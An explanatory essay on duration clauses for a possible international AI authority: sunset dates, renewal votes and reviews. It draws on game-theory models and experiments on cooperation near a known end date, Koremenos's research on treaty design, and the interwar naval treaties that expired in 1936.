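# Sunset clauses and periodic renewal as alternatives to permanent international AI bodies

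## What an end date, a renewal vote and a scheduled review each do

A sunset clause ends a law, treaty or public body on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. Legislatures attach such clauses to surveillance powers and government agencies, and states have written them into arms treaties and the mandates of United Nations bodies. The alternative is to create a permanent body and leave its members to amend it or withdraw. Governments have started to discuss an international body for advanced artificial intelligence, but not yet how long it should last.

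### What an AI authority would do

An AI authority would be an international body with binding power over advanced AI development. It might limit what anyone may build, inspect data centres to check compliance, license projects, or build the most advanced systems itself. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions under seven models. Some of these, such as building scientific consensus, need no power over anybody, but enforcing restrictions does, and a joint research project could acquire a great deal of it. The review also lists as an open design question what rules should govern changes to an institution's mandate as the technology changes.

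For example, *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes creating the IAIGO by treaty under the United Nations. The organization would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does intellectual work at or above human level across many fields. It would also coordinate an international AGI research programme, oversee deployment, track computing power and inspect facilities.

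Christoph's proposal shows why such a body needs some means of correction. One of its markers for AGI development is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. (One petaflop-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.) By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-3, a 2020 language model that fell far short of AGI, took about 3,640. A treaty with that threshold would have been out of date the day it was signed, and somebody would need the power to change it.

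No international AI authority exists as of early December 2026. The closest in legal form is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai in July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* counts 37 members, including eight that joined soon after the ceremony. The functions that the law professor Magliveras (2026) lists from the agreement include matching supply with demand among members, building capacity and aligning technical standards, but no power to limit, inspect or license anyone's AI. The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their job is to assess evidence and build agreement, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026).

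Governments and the UN Secretary-General are pressing for more oversight of AI. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt but that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI. He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). That same week more than twenty countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight of frontier models, the most capable ones available. On 23 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risk (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to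 establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that it should have "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The call to begin discussions suggests that this is still at an early stage. The United States also opposes global governance of AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

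### Why for good, and why not

The case for permanence is that if advanced AI can do irreparable harm, and if anyone with enough chips and the right methods can build it, the danger will still be there in ten years, and a safeguard that ends sooner only postpones it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses the term existential security for a condition in which existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential, is low and stays low. Staying low matters most, because even a small risk accumulates. A risk of 1 per cent a decade comes to nearly 10 per cent over ten decades and about 63 per cent over a hundred. The protection therefore has to last, though not necessarily the first body that provides it. A series of ten-year mandates would do just as well if every renewal succeeded, but if each had a 95 per cent chance of going through, the chance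 of ten in a row would be only about 60 per cent.

One argument for an end date is the fear that the body itself could become too powerful to remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project's board would by default decide what its systems are aligned to. If those systems then sped up AI research enough, the project could get so far ahead that nobody outside could check it, and it alone would decide whether to hand power back. Forethought, a research group, holds its conclusions weakly and does not offer them as all-things-considered advice. Still, it thinks this scenario counts in favour of an "explicitly interim" arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, and cites the satellite consortium Intelsat as a precedent. The reason it gives is that designing such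 a government well is very hard, and people will do it better later, after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. The fear of a body that nobody can remove adds a second reason, but a project that powerful could also ignore its own end date. The date helps only if it falls while the members can still enforce it, for instance because they control the supply of chips.

### Six ways to write the duration clause

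Treaty drafters have options other than permanence and a fixed term. The wordings in italics are invented examples.

The first option is indefinite duration with withdrawal: *This Agreement has unlimited duration. Any party may withdraw on twelve months' written notice.* The second sentence is a withdrawal clause, which lets one party leave after giving notice, whatever the treaty's duration, while the agreement continues among the rest. WAICO has such a clause in Article 17. Magliveras reports that a member must give at least a year's notice and, after leaving, still owes any existing obligations, such as its budget contributions. If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets general rules for treaties, lets a party withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the party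 must give twelve months' notice.

A treaty can set a fixed term in one line: *This Treaty remains in force for ten years.* When the term ends, the obligations end for all parties at once, and nobody has to vote, give notice or explain why. The parties can sign a successor, but they need fresh agreement from every state they want in it.

Under a fixed term with a renewal vote, a body's mandate ends on a set date unless its members vote to extend it under a stated voting rule. For example: *The Authority's mandate ends on 31 December 2036 unless two thirds of the members vote to extend it for five years.* The rule could instead require a majority or all of the members, and this choice matters at least as much as the date.

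Under an interim arrangement, the founding agreement binds its parties to negotiate a lasting one: *The parties shall open talks on a definitive agreement by 2030. This Agreement continues until the definitive agreement enters into force.* The second sentence keeps the interim body in place if the talks fail, conceivably for decades. If the drafters replace it with *This Agreement ends on 31 December 2032*, the body ends on that date even if nothing has been agreed to succeed it. Forethought asks for a binding agreement to renegotiate but does not specify whether the interim body should continue or end if the renegotiation fails.

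A scheduled review requires the parties to meet at set times to examine an arrangement and consider amending it. For example, a clause might read, *Every five years the parties shall meet to review this Treaty and may amend it by consensus.* If they can't agree on any changes, the existing rules stay in force.

The last type, the event-triggered review, takes place when a condition is met rather than on a set date: *If the Scientific Panel finds that an AI system meets the criteria in Annex B, the parties shall meet within sixty days to review the limits in Annex A.* This is useful in a field where five years may turn out to be far too long to wait. But somebody has to declare that the event has happened, and a state that expects to lose from the review can dispute the criteria, the evidence or the membership of the panel.

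### The default outcome and the veto

Two questions distinguish these clauses better than their names do. The first is what happens by default to the body or its rules if the parties agree on nothing by the date or, for a treaty with no date, if they never agree on anything. The second is who can block a change from that default.

| Clause | Default outcome | Who can block a change from it |
|---|---|---|
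| Indefinite duration with withdrawal | Body and limits continue | Enough members to defeat an amendment; nobody can block a departure |
| Fixed term | All obligations end | Any state that a successor treaty cannot do without |
| Fixed term with renewal vote | Mandate ends | Enough members to defeat the vote, or a single one if the rule is unanimity |
| Interim arrangement | Interim body continues or ends, depending on the text | Any state whose consent the lasting agreement needs |
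| Scheduled review | Body and limits continue unchanged | Any single member if amendment needs consensus |
| Event-triggered review | Body and limits continue unchanged | The same, and also anyone who can stop the finding |

The default can determine whether a body continues, even when its members' opinions are the same. Suppose an authority has thirty members, all of them vote, and every decision needs two thirds, or twenty votes. Eleven members can then end the body if it needs a vote to renew it, or keep it going if it needs a vote to close it. With between eleven and nineteen supporters, the body would therefore end under the first design and continue under the second. If decisions had to be unanimous, this would be true with anywhere from one to twenty-nine supporters.

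The same goes for repairing a bad rule. Suppose the thirty members wrote the 1,000 petaflop-day threshold into their treaty and one of them benefits from it. At a scheduled review that works by consensus, that member can keep the old number by refusing every new one. If the threshold had an end date, the old number would lapse even if the member refused. But a state that would prefer no threshold at all could then veto any renewal or replacement. An end date therefore shifts blocking power from states that like the present rules to states that would prefer none. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of state is the bigger worry, and for advanced AI the answer is not obvious.

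"Permanent" and "temporary" are rather loose labels for treaties. An indefinite treaty that any party may leave on one year's notice only ever guarantees one more year of a given member's compliance. A ten-year treaty with no withdrawal clause guarantees ten years at the start, and the time remaining drops below one year only after the ninth anniversary. The "temporary" treaty is therefore harder to leave for the first nine years. Many fixed-term treaties also have a withdrawal clause, in which case the guarantee lasts for the notice period or the remaining term, whichever is shorter. An indefinite treaty can also be ended altogether, since the Vienna Convention allows all the parties together to terminate a treaty at any time.

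The one real difference between withdrawal and expiry is that withdrawal releases a single state, while expiry releases them all. This difference may matter less for AI than in other fields. Guterres said, in remarks carried by allAfrica, that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI. If one of those countries left an indefinite treaty, the treaty would still bind the remaining members, but it might not be worth much without one of the states they had most wanted to bind.

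All this follows from the wording of the clauses. The only evidence of how governments behave once they know the end date is what they have done before. When states put an end date on a body or a set of limits, did the date help them fix what had gone wrong, or did they use the time to prepare for the limits to lapse?

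## How an end date changes what states do

An end date could make a bad international AI body easier to remove, and it could also change how states behave before that date.

### Blocked repeal and blocked renewal

Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789 that every law and every constitution expires naturally after 19 years. He began with public debt, writing that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden it for the next. He used a French mortality table to estimate how long a generation lasts, and calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He considered enforcing a law beyond that term an act of force rather than of right.

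Jefferson's argument about repeal is more useful here than his generational argument, which has little bearing on a ten-year mandate. Some might object that people can simply repeal an old law they dislike. Jefferson replied that the power of repeal "is not an equivalent" to an end date, because no form of government lets the majority always get its way without obstruction. He pointed to unequal representation, factions that take over public councils, bribery that corrupts them, and the various checks every proposal has to pass. He concluded that a law with an end date is much easier to manage than one that needs a repeal.

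Madison replied to Jefferson on 4 February 1790 that the obstacles that stop people from repealing a bad law also stop them from renewing a good one. He accepted that being able to reject a law protects people from oppression better than having to repeal it, but he thought it protected them poorly from anarchy. For example, unless the legislature passed new laws in time, most property rights would lapse with the old ones, and people who wanted to restore those rights would fight people who wanted to change them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and shrewder people would profit at the expense of the rest. He also feared that an expiring constitution could leave a country without a government for a time, and that periodic revision would create factions that would not otherwise form. He preferred to treat silence as consent, so that a law continues until people explicitly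 reject it. Still, he thought Jefferson's principle would be a healthy restraint on a generation that wanted to leave unjust burdens to its successors.

Both men were right about the obstacles, so the choice depends on how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm it does. Let *b* be the chance that a body has turned bad by a given date, *r* the chance that its supporters then block repeal, and *Lb* the loss to the members if a bad body continues. With a permanent body, the expected loss is *b* × *r* × *Lb*, assuming that nobody repeals a good body by mistake.

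Under a sunset clause, members may renew a bad body anyway, with chance *s*. They may also fail to renew a good one because somebody blocks the vote, with chance *n*, which costs them *Lg*. The expected loss is then *b* × *s* × *Lb* + (1 − *b*) × *n* × *Lg*. Expiry is the better choice when

*b*(*r* − *s*) × *Lb* > (1 − *b*) × *n* × *Lg*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.1, *r* is 0.8 and *n* is 0.3. If members never renew a bad body (*s* = 0), an end date is better only if keeping a bad body does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as losing a good one. If they renew a bad body half the time (*s* = 0.5), the ratio has to exceed 9. If a bad body is as likely to be renewed as to survive attempts at repeal, an end date is never better, however much harm the body does. But if *b* is 0.5 and *s* is 0, the ratio only has to exceed about 0.4.

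Jefferson did not account for *s*, although his own list of impediments suggests that it could be high. Factions and bribes influence renewal votes too. If a few powerful states have captured an AI authority, they will take part in the renewal vote and can offer other states whatever the authority has given them in exchange for support.

The voting rule also moves *s* and *n* in opposite directions. Suppose an authority has thirty members who decide independently, and renewal must be unanimous. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of refusing to renew a good body, the vote fails about 45 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a bad body, that body survives only about 4 per cent of the time. Real governments don't decide independently, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect, not its size. A majority rule would make renewal easier for both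 good and bad bodies.

Disagreement about AI is mainly over the sizes of *Lb* and *Lg*. Somebody who mainly fears an unremovable world government will set *Lb* very high, while somebody who mainly fears uncontrolled AI will set *Lg* very high. *Lg* also depends on whether states can re-establish a good body after it lapses. If they can do so within a year, *Lg* is the harm from a one-year gap, which may be modest in most fields but would be large if somebody used the year to build a system that nobody could control.

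### Cheating in the last round

The comparison so far assumes that the type of clause states sign does not affect how they behave before the date. Game theorists have reason to doubt this, and their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

In a simple model, two states have agreed to limit their AI development, and each year each state either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state gets more by cheating whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so if they face this choice only once, both cheat, although both would have been better off complying. If they expect to face it again, each has a reason to comply, because a state that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later.

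Suppose a treaty lasts exactly ten years and both sides know it. In the tenth year, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. In the ninth, each side knows the other will cheat the next year regardless, so it gains nothing by complying, and both cheat again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. Taken literally, this argument, called backward induction, means that a ten-year treaty fails from the day it enters into force.

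*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that this conclusion depends on each player being sure of the other's options, motives and behaviour. If one player might comply for as long as the other does, the other has a selfish reason to comply too, at least until near the end.

A simplified version with the payoffs above shows how small that chance can be. Suppose a state can either cheat for all ten years or comply until the other side cheats, and thinks the other side has chosen one of the same two plans. Against a state that complies conditionally, compliance earns 30 in total and cheating earns 14. Against a state that always cheats, compliance earns 9 and cheating earns 10. Compliance therefore has the higher expected payoff if the state thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance, about 6 per cent, that the other side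 will comply conditionally. With a four-year treaty, that chance must exceed 20 per cent. With a two-year treaty, compliance has no advantage even if the state is certain that the other side will comply conditionally.

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna gave a different reply in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985). In the prisoner's dilemma, the last round has only one stable outcome, so nothing players do earlier can change it. In other games, the last round has two stable outcomes, one better for everyone, and players can promise to choose the better one only if nobody has cheated. Suppose that after an AI treaty lapsed, its members could settle into either wary restraint or an all-out race, and no state could gain by departing from either alone. If restraint was worth 3 more to each state than a race, the threat of losing that 3 would outweigh the 2 that a state gains by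 cheating the year before. The weak point is the assumption that restraint would be stable without a treaty. If it were, the treaty would be less necessary.

What states do also depends on how sure everyone is of the end date. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. A renewal vote creates much more doubt than that, because nobody knows whether the current term will be the last.

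### Experiments with a known end

In an experiment reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students play the prisoner's dilemma for money, with a new anonymous partner in each game. In half the sessions, students knew in advance whether a game would last one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would go on. Dal Bó set the odds so that these games had the same expected lengths as the fixed ones, so any difference had to come from knowing the end and not from the number of rounds.

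In the four-round games with a known end, the share of players who cooperated fell from 35 per cent in the first round to 22, 19 and then 11 per cent. In the dice games with an expected length of four rounds, it fell from 46 per cent to 41, 39 and 35. (These figures leave out each player's first three games, when most of the learning took place.) Cooperation in the known last round was about as low as in one-round games. Players seem to have anticipated the end, since fewer cooperated even in the first round than in the dice games. But about a third still cooperated in that round, which backward induction rules out for selfish players who are sure that the others are selfish too. And more than half of the players in the dice games cheated in the first round, although those games had no known end.

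In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) studied how play changes as players gain experience. Their 212 students at New York University played games with a known length of four or eight rounds, and each student played the same version 20 or 30 times with changing partners. In every version, two cooperators got 51 points each and two cheats got 39 each. When the temptation to cheat was weak, a lone cheat got 63 points and the victim 22. When it was strong, the cheat got 87 and the victim 5.

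The second column of the table shows how sure a player has to be that the partner will cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice. The calculation is the same as for the ten-year treaty above, but uses these payoffs. The last two columns cover the second half of the sessions.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds, weak temptation | 19% | 88% | 3% |
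| Four rounds, weak temptation | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 100% | 20% | 3% |

Hardly anyone cooperated in the last round of any version, but first-round cooperation varied enormously. It depended on how much cooperation was worth compared with the risk of cooperating while the other player defected. The two middle rows are evidence against the explanation that long games do better because people can't reason back through eight rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that both versions required the same confidence that the other player would cooperate, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them.

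Cooperation did unravel from the end, though slowly. Players learned to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat after it. A player whose partner will start to cheat in round seven does best to start in round six, and the partner can work that out too. Among pairs who started cooperating in the eight-round game with weak temptation, the most common round for cooperation to break down came one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 games, first-round cooperation in that version was still above 80 per cent. They also describe an online experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The round in which cheating began moved earlier as people gained experience but mostly stabilised within the first week, because about 40 per cent of them never cheated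 first.

Governments might do better or worse than students. They have far more at stake, and they employ people whose job is to think about the last year of a treaty. But they don't repeat the same treaty thirty times, and the unravelling in the laboratory came with practice.

### What a chance of renewal is worth

A renewal vote gives states something to lose in the final year of a term. How much they stand to lose depends on how likely renewal is and how long the new term would be.

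Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that states value a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9). Suppose also that members never renew the treaty if anyone has cheated, and that without a treaty both sides cheat every year and get 1 each. Cheating is most tempting in the last year of a term, because no guaranteed years remain to be lost. A state that cheats that year gets 5 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 2, but it gives up its chance of a new term, in which each year would be worth 2 more than a year without a treaty.

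If terms last *T* years and the chance of renewal is *q*, then a new term, including the chance of further ones, is worth

*V* = 2(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(*T*−1)) + 0.9^*T* × *q* × *V*

more than having no treaty. The state complies in the last year if 0.9 × *q* × *V* is at least 2. With one-year terms, this takes a renewal chance of about 56 per cent. With five-year terms it takes 23 per cent, and with ten-year terms only 16 per cent, because the prize is so much bigger. Below those levels, both states cheat in the last year, which rules out renewal, and backward induction sets in again. The figures are illustrations with made-up payoffs, not estimates for any real treaty.

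The two arguments about end dates therefore favor opposite term lengths. A short term gives members an earlier chance to end a bad body, but a long term does more to deter cheating because each renewal is worth more.

There is also a point beyond which no duration clause works. Suppose that the payoff for cheating alone is 23 instead of 5. Cheating now gains 20 at once. Even under a permanent treaty, the most a state can lose by it is 2 a year from next year onwards, which is worth 18 today. It therefore cheats whether the treaty lasts one year, ten years or for ever. (In the abstract game the two could still profit by taking turns to cheat, but it's difficult to imagine states agreeing to that with advanced AI.)

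Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each subject play between 23 and 77 games with no fixed end. When the payoffs were too poor to support cooperation in theory, cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. Making cooperation possible in theory was often not enough to produce it, even among experienced subjects.

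For AI, a lot therefore depends on how large a lead a state could gain by cheating and how long that lead would last. If the first state to build a much more capable system could keep its lead indefinitely, the temptation to cheat might well be on the scale of 23 rather than 5. States would then need to reduce the gain from cheating, for instance by detecting it early enough to stop it. They also need detection when the temptation is smaller, because members can't refuse renewal over a violation they never notice.

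### Preparation time

In these games a player can switch from compliance to cheating instantly, but a state usually has to build something first. Preparation time is the time a state needs before limits lapse to get ready to exceed them.

If a limit lasts five years and preparation takes two, a state that expects it to lapse will start preparing at the end of the third year. For the last two years, the state can obey every rule while getting ready for a breakout, a rapid move past the limit, on the day it ends. If mandates last only one year, the state will be preparing the whole time.

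A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would not in itself stop anyone from buying chips, building data centres or arranging power for a much larger run. The treaty would have to limit those things too, and many of them have ordinary commercial uses. A state that already has the data centres needs less time to prepare, so more of the term passes without preparation, but the other members get less warning.

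A good chance of renewal doesn't solve this problem if the vote comes on the last day, because a state that needs two years to prepare has to decide long before then whether to start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being caught unprepared is ten times as bad for a state as preparing. The state should then prepare whenever it thinks the chance of the limits lapsing is above 10 per cent. Even if renewal is 80 per cent likely, the chance of a lapse is 20 per cent, so every state prepares. Once they have bought the equipment, cheating is more tempting and renewal less attractive.

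One remedy is to vote early. If members decide three years before the end date, they know the outcome before anybody needs to start preparing. But under a five-year mandate, they would be judging the body on only two years of work.

A permanent treaty with a withdrawal clause also allows a state to prepare before the others know it is leaving. If leaving requires one year's notice, a state that needs two years to prepare can work secretly for the first year, give notice, and be ready on the day it is free. If the others start preparing when they receive the notice, they will be a year behind. A common end date removes this surprise, but it gives every member a reason to prepare at the same time.

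### Why states choose end dates anyway

States often agree to end dates, which suggests that these are less dangerous than backward induction implies. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that the typical one has a finite duration. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements do, as do just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos notes that treaties last indefinitely by default under customary international law, so states that want an end date have to choose one deliberately.

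Koremenos's explanation is that states often don't know how an agreement will work out for them. In the formal model of *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the parties learn only from experience how the gains will be divided. The more uncertain they are about this, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. Noise, her term for variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, has the opposite effect. The more noise there is, the less the parties can learn about how the agreement is working, and the less they gain from renegotiating it. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she also predicted that states would use finite terms more when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome. A test on a random sample of agreements supported these hypotheses.

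Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African states were expanding production and wanted room to grow. A permanent division would have been almost impossible to negotiate, but everyone could accept quotas for a limited term. The members changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had dropped from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. According to Koremenos, each agreement held because keeping to it for its limited term was in every member's interest. The end date therefore made the commitment more credible, whereas in the ten-year prisoner's dilemma it has the opposite effect.

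An end date can speed up negotiations too. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) analysed another random sample and found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as finite-term and other short-term agreements. This is consistent with states bargaining harder over terms that will bind them for longer. A few years of delay could do serious harm in the case of AI, so faster negotiation may be one of the better reasons for an end date.

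Koremenos collected the data behind her theory with unusual care. In a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) explains that she listed all the agreements under certain subject headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, then worked through them in random order. At least two trained coders read each agreement. Other people judged which problems the states had been trying to solve, so that knowing an agreement's design would not influence that judgement. Of the 145 agreements coded by then, 66 per cent involved high uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning future conditions or how the agreement would work in practice. Koremenos puts the share at 60 per cent in the later sample of 234.

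These figures may still not carry over to an AI authority. Most of the agreements don't create an international body. The counting rules also favour finite terms, because if states renegotiate an agreement four times, each new version can enter the sample separately, whereas a permanent treaty counts once. The coffee agreements would therefore have had several chances of selection. And only 27 per cent of the 145 agreements in the 2009 working paper had what Koremenos calls an enforcement problem, where states have an incentive to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the sample therefore provides little evidence about whether end dates are safe when states are tempted to cheat.

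AI limits would probably combine the two situations. Uncertainty about the technology and about who gains from the limits is very high, which in Koremenos's theory favours a finite term. But members would learn some things much faster than others. After five years they would have a fair idea of which countries' companies had lost business, but they might have almost no idea whether the limits had prevented a catastrophe, because five quiet years could mean either that the limits had worked or that there had never been any danger. A lapse might also be harder to recover from than it was for the coffee producers, who could lose money for a season and then try again if they failed to agree on new quotas in time.

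## The naval treaties that ended in 1936

People who fear that an end date leads states to prepare for a treaty's expiry can cite the treaties that limited the world's largest navies between the world wars. Two of them expired on 31 December 1936, and Britain started building two battleships the next day.

### Ratios, size limits and a pause

In Washington in February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop competing in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that most admirals considered decisive. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio between the three biggest navies was 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger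 than 16 inches. With some listed exceptions, the five powers could not start building any for ten years from 12 November 1921.

The signatories gave up ships they had already built or begun building. The American disposal list contained 15 finished ships and 13 unfinished ones. Japan gave up six that it was building and eight that it had planned, four of them with 18-inch guns. Each power could convert two of the ships it was giving up into aircraft carriers. In return for accepting a smaller fleet, Japan demanded and got a freeze on new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands.

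The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage over the next few years as the United States and Japan combined. A 1927 conference in Geneva ended without an agreement on these smaller ships.

The London Treaty of April 1930 filled the gap for the three biggest navies. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced on the naval history site NavWeaps, limits heavy cruisers to 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and its dominions, and 108,400 for Japan, and allows each of the three 52,700 tons of submarines. The parties also gave up their right to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, again with exceptions for France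 and Italy. The Washington Treaty's schedule would have let Britain and the United States each start ten in those years.

Japan's naval staff had insisted on 70 per cent of American strength in these smaller ships. The treaty gave Japan 69.75 per cent overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the United States agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would still have about 72 per cent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935, when the parties were due to meet again. As with the coffee quotas, the limited term probably helped a dissatisfied party accept a share that it would have refused in a permanent agreement.

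### Two duration clauses

Article XXIII of the Washington Treaty combined a minimum term with a notice rule. The treaty "shall remain in force until the 31st December, 1936". If no party gave notice at least two years before that date, "it shall continue in force until the expiration of two years" from the day notice was given. Notice in June 1930 would have ended the treaty at the end of 1936, while notice in June 1935 would have ended it in June 1937. All the parties had to meet in conference within a year of any notice.

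The treaty would therefore continue by default, but any one of the five governments could end it. Unlike an ordinary withdrawal, a single notice under Article XXIII ended the treaty "as regards all the Contracting Powers".

Most of the London Treaty's provisions had a fixed term. Its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines and its pause in battleship building would end on 31 December 1936 even if nobody gave notice, and the parties had to meet in 1935 to draw up a replacement. They made one part permanent, the rules on how submarines must treat merchant ships. These rules stayed in force when the rest expired, according to *Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments*, a summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

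### Before and after the date

*No Ratios*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, records that in November 1934 Japan's ambassador to the United States, Hirosi Saito, told an audience in Philadelphia that Japan would give notice to end the treaty and wanted a common upper limit for all navies. He delivered the notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. The letter, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), stated that the treaty would end after 31 December 1936. Saito's accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, that none had agreed, and that Japan had no intention of proceeding to "naval aggrandisement".

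By then the Japanese navy was already planning the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built. *Les cuirassés de la classe “Yamato”*, from the French specialist magazine Navires et Histoire des Marines du Monde, dates the general staff's decision to August 1934, four months before the notice. Designers prepared 24 versions in 1934 and 1935, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, according to the warship reference site Navypedia. By October 1935 they had settled on nine 18.1-inch guns.

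The conference meant to replace the treaties opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan asked for parity with the United States and Britain. Both refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. During the negotiations, Japan already had an outline design for a ship nearly twice the size the treaties allowed.

Britain was preparing too. The Royal Navy began planning new battleships in 1928, expecting to lay them down in 1931, but had to postpone them when the London Treaty extended the pause. It resumed planning in 1935. Big guns took so long to make that the Admiralty had to order them by the end of that year, before it knew the outcome of the conference. It chose 14-inch guns in October because Britain hoped the next treaty would set that limit.

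The table gives the dates for five of the ships that followed. *King George V*, the first of the British class, was laid down on the same day as *Prince of Wales*.

| Ship | Planned standard tonnage | Main design work | Ordered | Laid down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prince of Wales* (Britain) | 35,000 | 1928, then from 1935 | 29 July 1936 | 1 January 1937 |
| *Duke of York* (Britain) | 35,000 | Same class | 16 November 1936 | 5 May 1937 |
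| *Howe* (Britain) | 35,000 | Same class | 28 April 1937 | 1 June 1937 |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 64,000 | 1934 to March 1937 | March 1937 | 4 November 1937 |
| *Musashi* (Japan) | 64,000 | Same class | March 1937 | 29 March 1938 |

Britain and Japan both used the last years of the treaties to prepare to build battleships. This did not break the ban on building, because the treaties did not forbid designing or ordering a ship. Neither navy laid down a battleship early, although backward induction would have predicted open cheating well before the treaties ended. They kept to this rule, at least, perhaps because a battleship on a slipway is harder to hide than a drawing.

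The British ships are also weaker evidence of a breakout than their starting date suggests. Britain had to wait for the London Treaty's pause to end before building them, but they would have been legal if the Washington Treaty had continued. They were planned at exactly the Washington maximum tonnage (they came out somewhat heavier), with smaller guns than it allowed, and Britain had ten postponed replacements to build. The *Yamato*, at 64,000 tons, would have been illegal under the Washington Treaty at any time.

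### Whether the end date caused the race

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, the historian Stephen Pelz saw the failure of the 1935–36 conference as the start of the naval race that culminated at Pearl Harbor. Blaming the failure to renew the limits isn't quite the same as blaming their end date, but there are reasons to think the date contributed.

The London Treaty postponed ten British and ten American battleships but preserved the right to replace old ships later. When the pause ended, both navies could start on the backlog at once, and shipyards and rival admirals knew the date in advance. A pause that ended at different times for different ships would have produced less of a rush.

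Another reason is that the scheduled renegotiation gave the treaty's opponents in Tokyo a second chance. Admiral Kanji Katō, the chief of the naval staff, had fought the 1930 compromise and lost after Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi obtained the emperor's support. Katō's allies spent the next few years driving supporters of the treaty out of influential posts, and by 1935 his faction controlled the navy. Madison's worry about factions fits only in part. The renegotiation gave this faction a date to work towards, but the faction had existed since 1922, when Katō reacted to the Washington ratio by swearing that war with America had begun that day.

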